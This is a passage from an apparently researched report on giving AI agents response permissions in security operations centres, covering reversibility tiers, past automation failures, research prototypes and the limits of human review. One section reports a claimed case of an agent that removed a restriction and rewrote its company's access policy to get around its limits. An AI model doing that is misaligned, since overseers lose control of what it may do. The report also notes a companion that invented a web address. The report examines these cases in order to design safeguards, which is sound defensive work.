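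| **Delete files** | Recent work disappears | Hours, or never | One person or a whole department | Ask |
| **Wipe a machine** | Local data and evidence of the attack disappear | Hours to days, and some data never returns | Everyone who uses the machine | Ask |
| **Change access policy** | The wrong people get in, or the right ones can't | Minutes if the old version survives | Everyone the policy covers | Ask |

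The threshold rule can override these defaults. For example, a company could decide in advance to let the agent isolate a file server once ransomware is encrypting it. Because attackers favour Friday evenings, a company whose help desk closes at weekends would do better to have someone on call who can reconnect laptops than to forbid the agent from isolating them at those times.

For many actions that need approval, the agent can take a milder step while it waits. It can quarantine a file instead of deleting it, or isolate a machine instead of wiping it, which also preserves the evidence. It might cut a server's internet connection while leaving its internal connections open. The milder step gives the person deciding on the harsher one more time, provided it stops the attack and is easy to undo.

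### Actions that are harder to classify

Ending a login session is irreversible, since nobody can restore the old session, but the user can usually start a new one within a minute. Isolating a hospital's patient monitor is easy to reverse, since an analyst can reconnect it with one click, but nurses at the central station may miss an alarm while it is offline, and reconnecting it later does not undo any harm to the patient. The agent should therefore ask before isolating such a device, and it should ask someone who knows whether a patient is using it, which a SOC analyst usually doesn't. The hospital can also prepare a narrower response that blocks the device's internet traffic but keeps its connection to the central station.

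The reach of a command can vary widely with its target. Locking an employee's account affects one person, but companies also create accounts for software, and locking one of these could stop the payroll or the nightly backup. No employee would be locked out and call the help desk, so the failure might go unnoticed until payday. An agent allowed to lock accounts therefore needs a reliable list of those it must not lock.

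A closed alert is easy to reopen, so most of the time it takes to undo a wrong closure is spent waiting until somebody has a reason to look at it. With a quiet intruder, that can take months, and by then the company may have deleted the logs that an investigation would need. Software can shorten the wait by reopening a closed alert whenever a new signal involves the same account or machine, much as automatic expiry limits how long a wrong block lasts. Automatic reopening fails if the attacker sets off no further signals, so the SOC still needs to test the agent with planted attacks.

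Scale can also make an easily reversed action slow to undo. An administrator can release one quarantined email in a minute. But in February 2026, Microsoft changed a rule meant to catch more sophisticated phishing, and the new version quarantined legitimate messages. According to Microsoft's service notice *EX1227432* (2026), the incident began on 5 February and ended on 12 February, after Microsoft had released the last of the messages. A message about a meeting on 6 February would have been useless by then. An agent that may quarantine a single email should still ask for approval before it creates a rule that applies to everyone's email.

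### What past failures cost

Security software has acted automatically on large numbers of computers for decades, and recovery from its worst mistakes can be slow. None of the four failures below involved an AI agent. CrowdStrike's was a faulty update that crashed computers rather than a response to a supposed attack, but it shows how far one error can spread and how long repairs can take.

| Failure | Cause | Scale | Recovery |
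|---|---|---|---|
| **McAfee, April 2010** | An antivirus update mistook svchost.exe, a Windows system file, for a virus and removed it | Less than 0.5% of business customers, by McAfee's estimate | Hours to days, with staff repairing many machines by hand |
| **Microsoft, January 2023** | A faulty Defender rule deleted program shortcuts | Organisations that had set the rule to block; total unknown | Days, and some shortcuts had to be made again by hand |
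| **CrowdStrike, July 2024** | A faulty content update crashed Windows | About 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate | About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online after ten days |
| **Microsoft, September 2026** | Defender wrongly classified Google links as malicious | Unknown | About seven and a half hours |

Correcting the source of an error may not repair the damage. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed could not stay running long enough to receive the correction. Technicians had to start them in a repair mode and delete one file, and they often needed a recovery key for the encrypted disk. The repair took a few minutes per machine, so a large company needed days to finish it.

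McAfee's failure in 2010 shows how an action can disable the means of reversing it. Antivirus software normally quarantines files so that administrators can restore them. But without svchost.exe, the affected Windows XP computers lost their network connections and many restarted repeatedly, so administrators could not send them the repair over the network. According to news reports at the time, hospitals in Rhode Island postponed operations and turned away emergency patients who had no serious injuries.

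The harm from Microsoft's 2023 rule was milder because the programs still worked and people had lost only the shortcuts they used to open them. Microsoft's corrected rule stopped further deletions but could not bring back the missing shortcuts. The company then published a script that recreated them for common programs. If the rule had quarantined the shortcuts instead of deleting them, Microsoft could have restored all of them with the same method.

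The blocking of Google links was easier to reverse because it changed nothing on people's computers. Defender's Safe Links feature checks a link with a central service when someone clicks on it, so Microsoft only had to correct that service. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* reports that the incident affected links in emails and Teams messages. BleepingComputer reports that copying a link into a browser did not get round the block, and that Microsoft classed the incident as an advisory, a label it usually gives to problems of limited scope. The exact hours are uncertain, because TechSpot reports that Microsoft resolved the problem at 10:17 UTC, while BleepingComputer reports that the company first acknowledged it at 10:30.

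Similar mistakes keep happening. In September 2025, an anti-spam service blocked safe links and quarantined some emails because it misjudged web addresses that contained other addresses, according to Microsoft's *MO1148487*. In April 2026, a Defender update flagged two legitimate root certificates as malicious, according to *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware* (2026), a notice from Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team. Computers use root certificates to check that websites and software are genuine, so a computer that stopped trusting them could reject the software meant to repair it.

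These cases are well known because they were large or embarrassing, so they can't show how often automatic responses go wrong. They do show that a vendor has much wider reach than an agent inside one company. A vendor has this reach when it runs the same agent for thousands of customers or changes the model behind all those agents on the same day.

### The agent that rewrote its company's policy

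Changing access policy carries a further danger, because the policy may be what limits the agent. The usual example is an agent at an unnamed Fortune 50 company. Kaspersky, warning about autonomous SOCs, says the agent "went rogue" and rewrote access policies, but gives no source.

The story comes from a talk by George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, at the RSAC security conference in San Francisco. RSAC (2026) lists his twenty-minute keynote for 24 March and says he will reveal "three critical failures", without describing them. VentureBeat (2026) published the fullest early account. The agent belonged to the company's chief executive and, while trying to fix a problem, removed a restriction that was blocking it. Every identity check passed, and the company discovered the change by accident.

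SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026) reports a different version, in which a company gave an agent its security policy and the agent rewrote the policy to get around the limits. The two accounts may describe the same event, but neither mentions a security agent or an alert. A later article in VentureBeat (2026) calls the action "catastrophic" without describing any damage.

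The case is poorly attested because all public information about it comes from Kurtz, whose company, CrowdStrike, sells software for monitoring AI agents. Nobody has named the affected company or published a technical report. Kurtz may well have described a real incident accurately, since CrowdStrike works inside many large companies. But his account isn't evidence of how often agents do this, and it doesn't directly concern agents in a SOC.

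The precaution it suggests is sensible even if the details are wrong. If every identity check passed, the agent's account must have had permission to edit the policy that forbade what the agent was trying to do. An organisation can prevent this by giving the agent an account that can't change its own permissions, the list of actions it may take, or the logs that record those actions. Requiring the agent to seek approval for policy changes is weaker, because an agent that can edit the policy can also remove that requirement.

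### Designs that tie permission to reversibility

Several research designs from 2026 build such limits into the software around the agent. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, tie permission most directly to reversibility, with three tiers:

- The agent can gather information freely.
- It can take reversible steps, such as quarantining an inbox, once a second model has checked its reasoning.
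- It needs a person's approval for irreversible steps.

The agent must also write a script to undo each action it proposes, and an analyst can run the script with one click. Before acting, the system tests the action on a simulated copy of the network to see whether it would, for example, cut off the only server that translates website names into addresses.

The design is inconsistent about what the agent may do alone. Vallabhaneni and colleagues let reversible containment run automatically in one place but elsewhere require a person to approve any change to the infrastructure. They also count disconnecting a computer as irreversible, although an analyst can reconnect it. That may be a sensible precaution, but it sorts the action by potential harm rather than reversibility. A buyer of a similar product should ask for the full list of actions in each tier, since the labels could refer to either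 harm or reversibility.

Their experiments tested detection and speed. On eight days of previously unseen login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, 91% of the system's alarms were real and it caught 87% of the simulated attackers' activity. It took a median of 6.3 seconds to produce a recommendation. The timed stages end when the explanation appears on the analyst's screen, although Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe them as a full cycle including human approval. They report no test of the undo scripts or the simulated network. The trained part of the system chooses only between ways of investigating and a final verdict, so the results don't show whether it would pick a safe containment action.

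In *AgentSOC*, Roy and Singh (2026) instead rank actions by a score, which is 0.7 times how well the action would contain the attack minus 0.3 times its business impact, both rated from 0 to 1. In their example, an attacker uses a finance employee's stolen password to request access to a database server. Isolating the employee's workstation scores 0.599, disabling the account 0.498 and only monitoring 0.105. High-impact responses go to an analyst, while lower-risk ones can run automatically.

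The score contains no term for reversibility or for the probability that the attack is real. Wiping the workstation might stop the attack completely, which would give it a containment value of 1. It would then score 0.4 even with the greatest possible business impact, nearly four times as much as monitoring. Only the separate impact limit could block the wipe, and only if someone had estimated the impact correctly. Roy and Singh used simplified estimates of impact. They tested the design on 5,000 login events and an invented network of 50 machines, and ran every action as a dry run. They mention ways to undo actions as a safety feature, but leave the production-grade connections that support them to future work.

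*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) went further and let agents act, although only in a test network. Each agent comes with a file that lists the actions it may request. Ordinary software reads the agent's final report and rejects it if the format is wrong or the action isn't on the list. The list does not sort actions by reversibility, but whoever writes it can leave out anything that is hard to undo. The experiment permitted only one action, blocking network traffic to a particular address and port (the number that identifies a service at that address).

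The agents faced the same simulated ransomware attack 18 times, with three different language models. In 13 trials they blocked the attacker within 26 to 76 seconds of the first request to the model, and no files left the network. In the other five, the attack spread to seven machines and took four files. Four of those failures occurred because the model did not produce a report in the required format, and the fifth because it did not classify the activity as a confirmed attack. Under strict checking, a badly formatted report can therefore stop a correct response as well as a harmful one. The failure rate depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.2 contained all six of its attacks, while the older GPT-4o mini contained two of six.

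In one trial, the agent limited the reach of its response by blocking only the port the attacker was using. The attacker's traffic and legitimate monitoring data were going to the same outside address on different ports, so blocking the whole address would have cut off the monitoring too.

Barbieri and colleagues tested no harmless cases, so their experiment gives no false positive rate. Their system does not yet support blocks that expire, exceptions for important machines or approval by more than one person. It also blocks an address before checking whether the agent had actually seen it in the logs. An attacker can influence those logs and might provoke a harmful response, but the agent could still request only the actions on its list. How much protection this gives depends on the list, because even blocking a single port could interrupt anything from one employee's traffic to all of the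 company's orders.

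## What human review adds and when it fails

Having an agent ask before it acts prevents a mistake only if an analyst has time to look at the case and judges it better than the agent did. Analysts can review only so many cases, tend to miss rare attacks, and sometimes adopt the agent's errors. A SOC therefore has to measure its reviewers' performance as well as the agent's.

### How many cases analysts can review

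In the SOC with 3,000 alerts a day, the agent flags about 153. If it escalates all of them and each takes ten minutes to review, the reviews take about 25 hours a day, more than three analysts can do in a full shift. Fewer than three of the 153 are real attacks, so the SOC spends almost nine hours on review for every real attack among them.

Ten minutes is probably too low. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou worked as entry-level analysts in a university SOC and timed themselves on eight real tickets, handling each once by hand and once with an AI agent. Each ticket took 9 to 18 minutes by hand. The four they worked by hand first, before they knew what the agent would find, took 16 minutes on average. At that rate, 153 cases would take about 40 hours. At the 75 minutes that Kohgadai reports for a thorough investigation, they would take about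 190 hours.

Suppose the SOC can spare one analyst for eight hours. At ten minutes a case, the analyst finishes 48 cases and leaves 105 unread. If the cases come in random order, the analyst reaches, on average, fewer than one of the three real attacks. Escalating the unread cases has the same effect as letting the agent close them, except that the agent logs them as passed to a person.

### Why people miss rare attacks

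Even if the SOC hires enough analysts to open all 153 cases, they still have to recognise the three attacks among them. People miss a larger share of targets as those targets become rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested how the frequency of email attacks affects their success. Participants did a simulated office job with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because automation that removes more attacks leaves people less able to spot the ones that remain. They add that an attacker could create these conditions on purpose.

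*A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) reports that the participants were 30 undergraduates with brief training who did not know how common the attacks were. At a 1% attack rate, each person saw only about three attacks, so the experiment is better evidence that detection falls than of how much it falls.

Experience does not stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that mammogram readers missed cancers when 1% of cases had one, although readers found the same cancers when half did. In a simulated baggage search cited by *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. SOC analysts compare records rather than look for shapes in images, so the size of the effect may differ for them. *Cry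 Wolf* (2020), which offers a platform for experiments with security analysts, notes that researchers had published few quantitative studies of them.

An agent can make attacks more or less common among the cases analysts see. The example agent raises the share of real attacks from 0.1% of all alerts to 1.9% of escalated ones, which should help analysts. But if the SOC then lets the agent contain threats on its own for the rule that fires ten times a day, most real attacks leave the queue, and the share among the remaining cases falls to about 0.6%. The permission may still be worthwhile, but the SOC should expect its analysts to miss a larger share of the attacks that remain.

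False alarms also reduce trust. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is ignoring it, often after many false alarms. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* reports that earlier research on alerting systems found that false alarms did more harm than missed events to how people worked with the system. An analyst who refused all of the example agent's requests without reading them would be right 98% of the time, and after a few weeks refusing them may become a habit.

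Many attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at. The paper's own remedy was to add cases with a known target. In one experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the images contained one. Adding 50 images with a T, each followed by feedback, improved detection in the other images without a noticeable increase in false alarms. But later experiments suggested that the benefit was largely limited to targets resembling the added ones.

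Airport screeners work with planted images of weapons, mainly for training and to monitor performance. A SOC that plants attacks to test its agent could also use them to test its analysts, as *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes. It is less clear whether planted attacks would keep analysts alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. A SOC that plants attacks should vary them, or analysts may learn to notice only the kinds it plants.

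### When people accept the agent's verdict

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, is the opposite of disuse. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice, for example by approving the isolation of a healthy server, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not report it.

In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task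 from their own job. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), some studies found that people relied more on automation when hurried, and others found that they relied on it less.

So we cannot assume that security analysts simply approve whatever an agent proposes. Microsoft tested this directly with analysts in a trial of its Phishing Triage Agent.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

Companies encourage employees to report suspicious emails, most of which turn out to be harmless. Microsoft's agent sorts these reports and explains each verdict. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, describes a trial with 167 security analysts from outside the company. He assigned them at random to three groups:

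- 52 analysts worked without the agent and saw the emails in random order.
- 56 analysts saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it called malicious first.
- 59 analysts saw the emails in the agent's order but did not know that an AI had sorted them.

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono created mistakes to study by reversing its verdict on ten malicious and five harmless emails and attaching a plausible explanation to each. Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent's verdict was correct for 23 of them and had been reversed for the other two, one malicious and one harmless.

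The results below compare the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts with those who worked without it:

| The email and the agent's verdict | Analysts wrong without the agent | Analysts wrong with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious, and the agent said so** | 18% | 12% |
| **Harmless, and the agent said so** | 35% | 14% |
| **Malicious, but the agent called it harmless** | 17% | 46% |
| **Harmless, but the agent called it malicious** | 48% | 54% |

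The agent helped analysts recognise harmless emails, but when it wrongly labelled an email harmless, they were much more likely to miss the attack. The increase is probably between about 12 and 46 percentage points, a wide range because each analyst saw only one such email.

Some of the extra misses may have come from sensible reasoning. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, and their pay depended on both score and speed. Under this scoring, calling an email malicious earns more points on average whenever the chance that it is malicious exceeds 20%. Bono had told the group with the agent that its "harmless" verdicts were right 95% of the time, which leaves a 5% chance that such an email is malicious. Anyone who believed him needed fairly strong evidence to overrule a "harmless" verdict.

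Bono found no significant change in how analysts handled the agent's "malicious" verdicts. Analysts with the agent also spent 53% more time on malicious emails, about 2.8 minutes each instead of 1.9. The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match its totals only as minutes. He concluded that the analysts were not accepting "malicious" verdicts without checking them.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it offers little reassurance to a SOC that relies on people to stop wrongful containment. Analysts accepted 54% of the agent's false accusations, so their review would have prevented fewer than half of the wrongful actions. They did almost as badly without the agent, which suggests that the emails were hard to judge or that the scoring encouraged suspicion. The trial was also too small to rule out that seeing a false accusation raises analysts' error rate by 20 percentage points or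 more.

Mistakes at these rates would greatly lower the threshold for an agent to act without asking. Suppose reviewers approved 54% of wrongful requests to cut off the payment server and refused 12% of justified ones. With the same costs as before, including a further $1 million of damage from each dismissed attack, the threshold would fall from 80% to about 46%, assuming nobody checks the action afterwards. Someone deciding whether to shut down a server would presumably take more care than someone judging an email in two minutes, so a SOC should measure its own reviewers' error rates before using such figures.

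### The case for closing harmless emails automatically

Microsoft's product closes the emails it classifies as harmless, and analysts see only the rest. In the trial, Bono instead had analysts judge every email, then calculated what would have happened if they had seen only the ones the agent flagged.

On this calculation, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. About 83% of the gain came from skipping the emails the agent closed, and 17% from seeing its verdicts and explanations. The gain is large because only about 12% of the reported emails were malicious, so a perfect agent would remove seven of every eight emails from the queue.

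The 6.5-fold figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, an assumption based on a sample with only 11 malicious emails. In Microsoft's larger internal tests, the agent detected around 80% of malicious emails, and around 80% of the emails it flagged were malicious. With that accuracy, the gain is still large, at 5.0-fold, or 3.1-fold if 20% of emails are also malicious.

Bono gives two further reasons for autonomous closure. The first is that it did not significantly reduce recall, the share of malicious emails that agent and analysts together identify. With the agent's accuracy set at 80%, recall was 70%, compared with 79% for analysts working without it. Adjusting for experience reduced the gap to 4 points, which could be due to chance. But the reported statistics are also consistent with a fall of about 15 points. The trial was too small to show whether recall stayed within about 3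 points of manual work, which Bono had set out to learn.

His second reason is that analysts usually agree with the agent's "harmless" verdicts, so asking them to check adds little. Yet analysts caught 54% of the planted misses even after seeing the agent's wrong verdict. If they checked every email, recall would be about 81%, compared with 70% under autonomous closure.

The better argument for autonomous closure is that these checks take a lot of time. Each analyst had 20 emails that the agent called harmless, and checking them took 36 minutes at 1.8 minutes each. That is about 67 minutes for every malicious email caught. At Microsoft's actual rate of 12% malicious emails, it would be about two hours, or $165 at $80 an hour. Some companies would gladly pay that to stop a phishing email. In the SOC with 3,000 alerts a day, only one in about 19,000 closed alerts is a missed attack, and reading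 that many would take over 3,000 hours at ten minutes each. Autonomous closure therefore makes much more sense there than in Microsoft's trial.

The trial also leaves out much of what happens in ordinary work. It took each analyst less than an hour, so it can't show how attention changes over months. One in five emails was malicious, so the analysts had little chance to stop expecting attacks. Bono made the planted misses from emails that the agent had recognised as malicious, and the emails that fool it in practice may be harder for people too. The analysts didn't have to decide whether to contain anything. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, though he also published the results that count against it.

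### Disagreements in a working SOC

Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (September 2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an AI companion for a university SOC and let experienced analysts choose whether to use it on live cases. The companion could search logs and draft a report with a verdict and a recommendation, but it could not change any system. An analyst wrote and signed the final report. Six analysts used the companion on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026.

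The analysts reused at least some of its text in 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. The published totals give this breakdown:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst agreed | Analyst's verdict otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign** | 38 | 38 | None |
| **Uncertain** | 40 | 12 | 26 benign, 2 malicious |
| **Malicious** | 30 | 22 | 7 benign, 1 uncertain |

Analysts struck out the recommended action in 34 of the 70 tickets that the companion had classified as uncertain or malicious. In two of those 34, someone had already taken the action. If the companion had carried out its recommendations without review, it would often have acted where an experienced analyst saw no need.

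In many of these cases, the analyst knew something the companion did not. Of the 26 uncertain cases that analysts closed as benign, 15 involved a tunnelling service that hides where a connection leads. Such a tunnel would be suspicious in a bank, but students at the university often run them on their own devices. Once someone writes this down, an agent can use it too, so the SOC doesn't have to ask a person the same question every time.

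In other cases, the analyst and the companion had the same facts but weighed them differently. Four of the seven outright conflicts concerned incoming traffic that the firewall had already blocked. The companion called it malicious because it matched a known attack pattern, while the analysts closed the tickets because nothing had got through. Only one of the seven was a clear error. The companion reported a malware sample as if it had been on the computer, when the alert had only linked to it as background reading.

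The analysts' agreement with all 38 benign verdicts is harder to interpret. Perhaps the companion was right every time, or perhaps the analysts checked these verdicts less carefully, as in Microsoft's trial. Nobody investigated the tickets independently, so we can't tell which. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the companion and may have avoided difficult ones.

The analysts insisted on evidence they could check. At first the companion described its search results in text, and analysts used it on only three tickets in more than four weeks. Banstola and colleagues then made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Over the last four weeks of the recorded period, analysts used it for 48% of the SOC's tickets. Separate software takes the screenshots, but the language model writes the text and can invent facts. On one ticket, the companion had invented a web address that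 looked just like a genuine finding, and the analyst found out only by asking where it came from.

Analysts also showed signs of growing dependence on the companion. They deleted its expressions of doubt from 26 reports, which meant later readers would not know it had been unsure. Near the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Banstola and colleagues consider their observations reassuring about excessive trust, but they built the tool. They also note that analysts used it at their own risk and might be less careful if management formally approved it.

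### How checking fades over time

The practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues expected careful checking to decline. Asked to rate five risks of language models, they put over-reliance highest, above invented facts and leaks of confidential data. One SOC manager explained that people could see the model working well, skip a review because that is easier, and keep skipping reviews until the model is making decisions nobody meant to give it. A few interviewees admitted they did not always check the model's output.

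The interviewees blamed people more than the technology. They said that time pressure and exhaustion tempt analysts to accept an answer, and that analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. One also feared that new analysts would never learn to investigate without help. These are opinions from 25 people, and no one measured how their checking changed. But Microsoft's trial was too short to detect a decline in checking, and the companion study had no independent check that would have revealed one.

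Many analysts may not want to share decisions with a machine. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts and found that they preferred work to be either entirely human or fully automated, with little desire for arrangements in between, such as escalation. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, studied 892 Reddit posts about language models in security work. Posters mostly used the models as aids and rarely gave them full control, but they repeatedly complained about having to verify the output. Analysts have good reason to resent checking an agent's work if it takes as long as doing the investigation themselves.

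### Designing a useful escalation

Researchers have tested only some of the common advice on security analysts:

| Feature of the escalation | Tests on security analysts |
|---|---|
| **Few cases** | Indirect evidence from Microsoft's calculation |
| **Evidence that is quick to check** | One small experiment and the companion study |
| **Evidence before the agent's verdict** | None known |
| **The reviewer's own judgement first** | None known |
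| **A default if nobody answers** | None known |

A SOC can base the number of cases it escalates on how much time its analysts have for reviews. In two hours a day, they can review 12 cases at ten minutes each. For the example agent to stay within that limit and still detect 95% of attacks, its false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.3%. About one in four escalated cases would then be a real attack, which should also make attacks easier to notice. Grouping cases by cause and letting the agent take easily reversed actions without approval would shorten the queue further.

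Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose escalating an alert whenever its probability of being an attack exceeds a threshold based on costs. They add a safety rule that also escalates alerts with a probability near 50%. The safety rule never changes a decision, because the threshold is 9% at the costs they chose. They simulated the analysts' choices with fixed rules and have so far only planned a study with people.

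Each request should include evidence that the reviewer can check quickly. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of presenting an AI recommendation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts:

| What accompanied the recommendation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| **A confidence level** | 65% |
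| **A short written explanation** | 71% |
| **What would have changed the recommendation** | 78% |
| **A confidence level, with an explanation on request** | 82% |

The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Less experienced participants sometimes accepted fluent explanations uncritically. No one worked without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four formats was better than no advice. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

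Research on other kinds of work also suggests caution about explanations. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely too much on an AI, but they reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. A request to isolate a laptop should therefore link to the suspicious login and the unknown program, so that the analyst can check the evidence instead of trusting the agent's summary. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, a review of 48 articles, also recommends showing how reliable the tool has been and which options it rejected. The suggestions are sensible, but the review did not test them.

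*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on an AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. In a SOC, the software could first show the analyst the login records, the device and its owner, and reveal the agent's verdict only after the analyst has chosen whether to isolate the laptop. If the analyst and the agent disagreed, the analyst could call the employee or ask a colleague.

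Microsoft's results suggest why showing analysts the agent's verdict after they decide could work better than hiding it. Analysts without the agent missed fewer of the planted attacks, but they also misjudged more than twice as many ordinary harmless emails. If analysts decide first, they might keep their independence and still benefit from the agent's advice. This takes longer, so a SOC might reserve it for decisions that could do serious harm, or use it on a random sample of cases to see how often analysts change their minds.

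Every request also needs a deadline and a default. Without them, if a request goes unanswered at 2 a.m., the attack continues until someone arrives. For a server, the software might page a second person after five minutes. If nobody responds within another five, the agent could take a milder step, such as cutting only the server's internet connection, provided the SOC has confirmed that this does little harm.

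A reviewer's failure to answer an approval request is not evidence of an attack. If the default is to shut the server down completely when nobody answers, the agent needs to be as confident as it would need to be to act without asking. Otherwise, a false alarm at night would do the damage the approval rule was meant to prevent. The SOC should also count how many requests expire unanswered. If most do, most decisions are being made without human review, even if the written policy requires human approval.

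## What automated response has done in use and in trials

Some security products have contained attacks without human approval for years, and others close millions of alerts that no analyst sees. Their records are the most direct evidence of what happens when nobody reviews a decision before the system acts on it. Vendors tend to publish the attacks their products stopped and leave out the mistakes, so it helps to know, for each record, how many actions the system took, how many were wrong, who judged them, what the count leaves out, and what people would have done instead.

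### How Microsoft's attack disruption works

The best-documented example is automatic attack disruption, which Microsoft added to its Defender security software in November 2022. Microsoft says Defender first combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, then identifies the accounts and devices that the attacker controls, and finally disables or contains them.

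Combining signals makes the evidence strong enough to act on. A network scan from an administrator's account may be routine maintenance. An innocent explanation is much less likely if someone reset that account's password at 4 a.m. and then used the account to attack the security software on a server.

Microsoft builds and tunes each detector in attack disruption, using decision trees, neural networks, models of how accounts and devices connect, and small language models. The system does not plan its own investigations as an AI agent does. Its record shows what automatic containment can achieve under those conditions, and a general-purpose agent could easily do worse.

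Defender contains an account by sending an instruction to every computer that runs its software. Microsoft explains that each computer can then refuse the account's logins, block its access to shared files, filter its remote commands and end its open sessions. Disabling the account only on the central server is weaker, because an attacker who controls that server can enable the account again.

Microsoft runs new detectors in audit mode, its version of shadow mode, before releasing them gradually. Analysts can undo every action and can release an account or device from the screen that lists what Defender did. Customers can exclude accounts, devices and internet addresses, although Microsoft advises against it.

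Customers choose an automation level for each group of devices. At the "semi" level, some repairs need approval, but according to Microsoft, attack disruption still acts without it. Only "no automated response" exempts a group from attack disruption. An organisation that chose "semi" to keep people in control may therefore have allowed autonomous containment without realising it.

Microsoft treats important servers differently from laptops. AvivSharon (2025), in *Automatic attack disruption*, explains that isolating a server that manages accounts or network addresses could disrupt the whole business. On such servers, Defender blocks only the functions the attacker is using.

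### The attacks it stopped

On a Sunday evening in June 2023, criminals using the Akira ransomware attacked an industrial engineering company. Working mainly from computers without Defender, they scanned the network and tried to disable security software. About half an hour later, they used a stolen account to try to encrypt other computers remotely. Defender had already contained the account, so the encryption failed on every computer running Defender. The attackers tried again later that day with other stolen accounts and failed again.

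People would probably have been too slow. The attack happened on a weekend and reached the encryption stage in about 30 minutes, while the average alert in Kohgadai's survey waits 55 minutes for an analyst.

The second case shows that people still have work to do after containment. In August 2023, an attacker reset the password of the main administrator account at a medical research lab. The attacker then scanned the network, connected to a database server and ran tools for stealing passwords. Defender contained the account, which stopped the scan. According to Microsoft's technical account of the attack, the lab's analysts then ended the attacker's sessions on two servers and disabled the account centrally, although Microsoft had announced that they "didn't even have to lift a finger".

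In October 2023, Microsoft reported that attack disruption had saved more than 6,500 devices from encryption since August, and that it had saved 91% of targeted devices. Both figures come from its internal data and are hard to interpret:

- Devices are not actions. Containing one account can protect thousands of devices, so 6,500 devices could represent only a few correct decisions.
- Some of the attackers were testers whom companies had hired, so some of the devices were never in danger of a ransom demand.
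- The 91% may leave out attacks that Defender never recognised.

Neither figure includes wrongful actions. An automatic system could have saved all these devices and also locked out many innocent employees.

### What "99% confidence" measures

Microsoft says it maintains at least 99% confidence for containment actions. It defines confidence as the precision of its detectors, measured on data from customers' networks. If this is correct, at most one in 100 of the detections behind these actions is wrong.

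A precision of 99% would be excellent, and it is a much stronger claim than a false positive rate of 1%. In the SOC with 3,000 alerts a day, a false positive rate of 1% would cause about 30 wrongful actions a day, and only about 9% of all actions would be right. A precision of 99% there would require a false positive rate of about 0.001%.

However, precision does not measure missed attacks. Defender could reach 99% precision by acting only on the most obvious attacks and leaving the rest to people. That might be a sensible policy, but a customer would need to know how many attacks people would still have to handle.

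Microsoft also evaluates each "detector hit" rather than each account or device, and one mistaken hit could lead Defender to contain several of them. A related feature, predictive shielding, makes mistakes even harder to count. Microsoft designed it to restrict accounts whose passwords an intruder may have obtained, before the intruder uses them. Suppose ten people have logged in to a laptop and an intruder steals one of their passwords. If Defender restricts all ten accounts, it has correctly detected one attack, but nine people whose passwords weren't stolen also lose access.

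Microsoft also judges its own results, classifying hits as right or wrong by combining its models' output, evidence from its other products and its experts' opinions. Customers may know about unusual but legitimate activity that none of these sources reveals.

Finally, an average across customers can hide large differences between them. Suppose each of 100 customers suffers one wrongful action a year, but ten of them face far more attacks than the others:

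| | 10 heavily attacked customers | 90 other customers | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct actions** | 9,810 | 90 | 9,900 |
| **Wrongful actions** | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| **Precision** | 99.9% | 50% | 99% |

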